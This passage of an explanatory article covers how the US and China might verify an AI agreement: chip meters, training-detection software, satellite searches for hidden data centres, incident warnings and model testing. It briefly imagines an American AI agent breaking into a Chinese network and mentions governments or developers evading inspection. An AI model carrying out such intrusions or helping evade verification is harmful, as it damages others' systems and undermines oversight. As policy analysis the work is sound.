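The most ambitious proposal is to make chips count their own calculations. In one design, thousands of small blocks spread across a chip each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new licence to continue. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that goes in and out of the chip.

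Such a chip could report how much computing its owner had done without disclosing the model or the data, and could even enforce a limit. But older chips would not have the meter, and a government with enough time and money might find a way to disable it. Ansari thinks the realistic aim is to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do with seals, rather than impossible.

Nobody has a working prototype, and Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need eighteen months to four years to develop such a chip. It would then take another four years for enough of the chips to come into use. H100s already have counters that track their calculations, but these were meant for finding faults, and a hostile owner could easily falsify them.

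China has already shown how it might react to a meter designed in America. In July 2025, after members of Congress proposed requiring AI chips to report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any. Beijing would accept a meter much more easily if Chinese engineers had helped design it and could take it apart.

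Software that identifies AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic is closer to being ready. Such classifiers have reached 95 per cent accuracy when the cluster's owner was not trying to deceive them. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 10 of every 1,000 jobs were training runs and the software correctly classified 95 per cent of both training runs and other jobs, it would flag about 59 jobs, of which only 9 or 10 would be training. Inspectors could use it to decide where to look, but not to prove a violation.

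### Why better algorithms weaken a limit on computing power

Whether a hidden data centre matters depends on how much computing an agreement allows. A site with 10,000 H100s is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at most, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run, so the whole site could manage about 4 × 10¹⁸. It would reach various limits in the following times:

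| Limit on one training run | Time for the site to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | About eight years |
| 10²⁶ operations | About nine and a half months |
| 10²⁵ operations | About a month |
| 10²⁴ operations | About three days |

Satellites could therefore do much of the searching if the limit were 10²⁷, though a country might still combine several hidden sites. Satellites would be nearly useless at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴, so the draft sets a low threshold for registering clusters. Sixteen H100s, the most an owner could leave unregistered, would need about five years to reach that limit.

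Better algorithms let a hidden site produce the same ability with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a sixth each year, an ability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two and a half years. The hidden site that once needed eight years to produce it would then need a month. Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but they would then have to find ever smaller sites. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other checks do.

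The draft treaty tries to slow the research behind these gains. But a new algorithm may be much harder for outsiders to spot than a large data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how inspectors might detect this research, and warns that studies like it could also help people evade inspectors.

### Which promises the two countries could check

A promise to warn the other side of AI incidents needs almost no inspection. If an American agent broke into a Chinese network and no warning came, Chinese investigators might trace the attack and discover the omission. If a warning did come, they could check its timing against their own records. Neither government would discover an incident that stayed inside the other's laboratories, but such incidents are also the least likely to hurt it. Regular drills would show whether each side responds when the other contacts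 it.

If the two countries agreed on a testing standard, American laboratories could easily check whether Chinese models met it, because they can download almost any leading Chinese model and test it without permission. Chinese laboratories cannot do this with the most capable American models. A laboratory in another country could test those models and report whether they passed, but it would see only the versions the developers gave it. The developers could still use a more dangerous version in private.

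Counting chips would do little to help verify a ban on one use of AI, such as designing biological weapons, because an existing model can answer a dangerous question on a handful of chips. Each country could test whether the other's public models refuse to help terrorists. But it would still have to rely on spies, defectors and evidence from biological laboratories to find out whether the other government had its own weapons programme. The ban might be worth having anyway, because it would give other countries a clear reason to act if such evidence appeared.

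A cap on AI training would need most of these checks. Satellites and chip records would locate the large data centres, and inspectors, connection limits and training records would show what happened inside them. If the cap were very high, the two governments could probably start with existing methods and tolerate some gaps. But if the computing needed for a dangerous ability keeps falling sixfold each year, a cap that satellites could help verify in early 2027 would be too high to prevent that ability by mid-2029. Chips with reliable meters would not be common before 2032, even if development started now.

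The two countries could start developing the meters and sensors together before agreeing on a cap, since Bucknall and colleagues consider this one of the safer kinds of joint research. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. Two years later their governments brought into force a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit underground tests.
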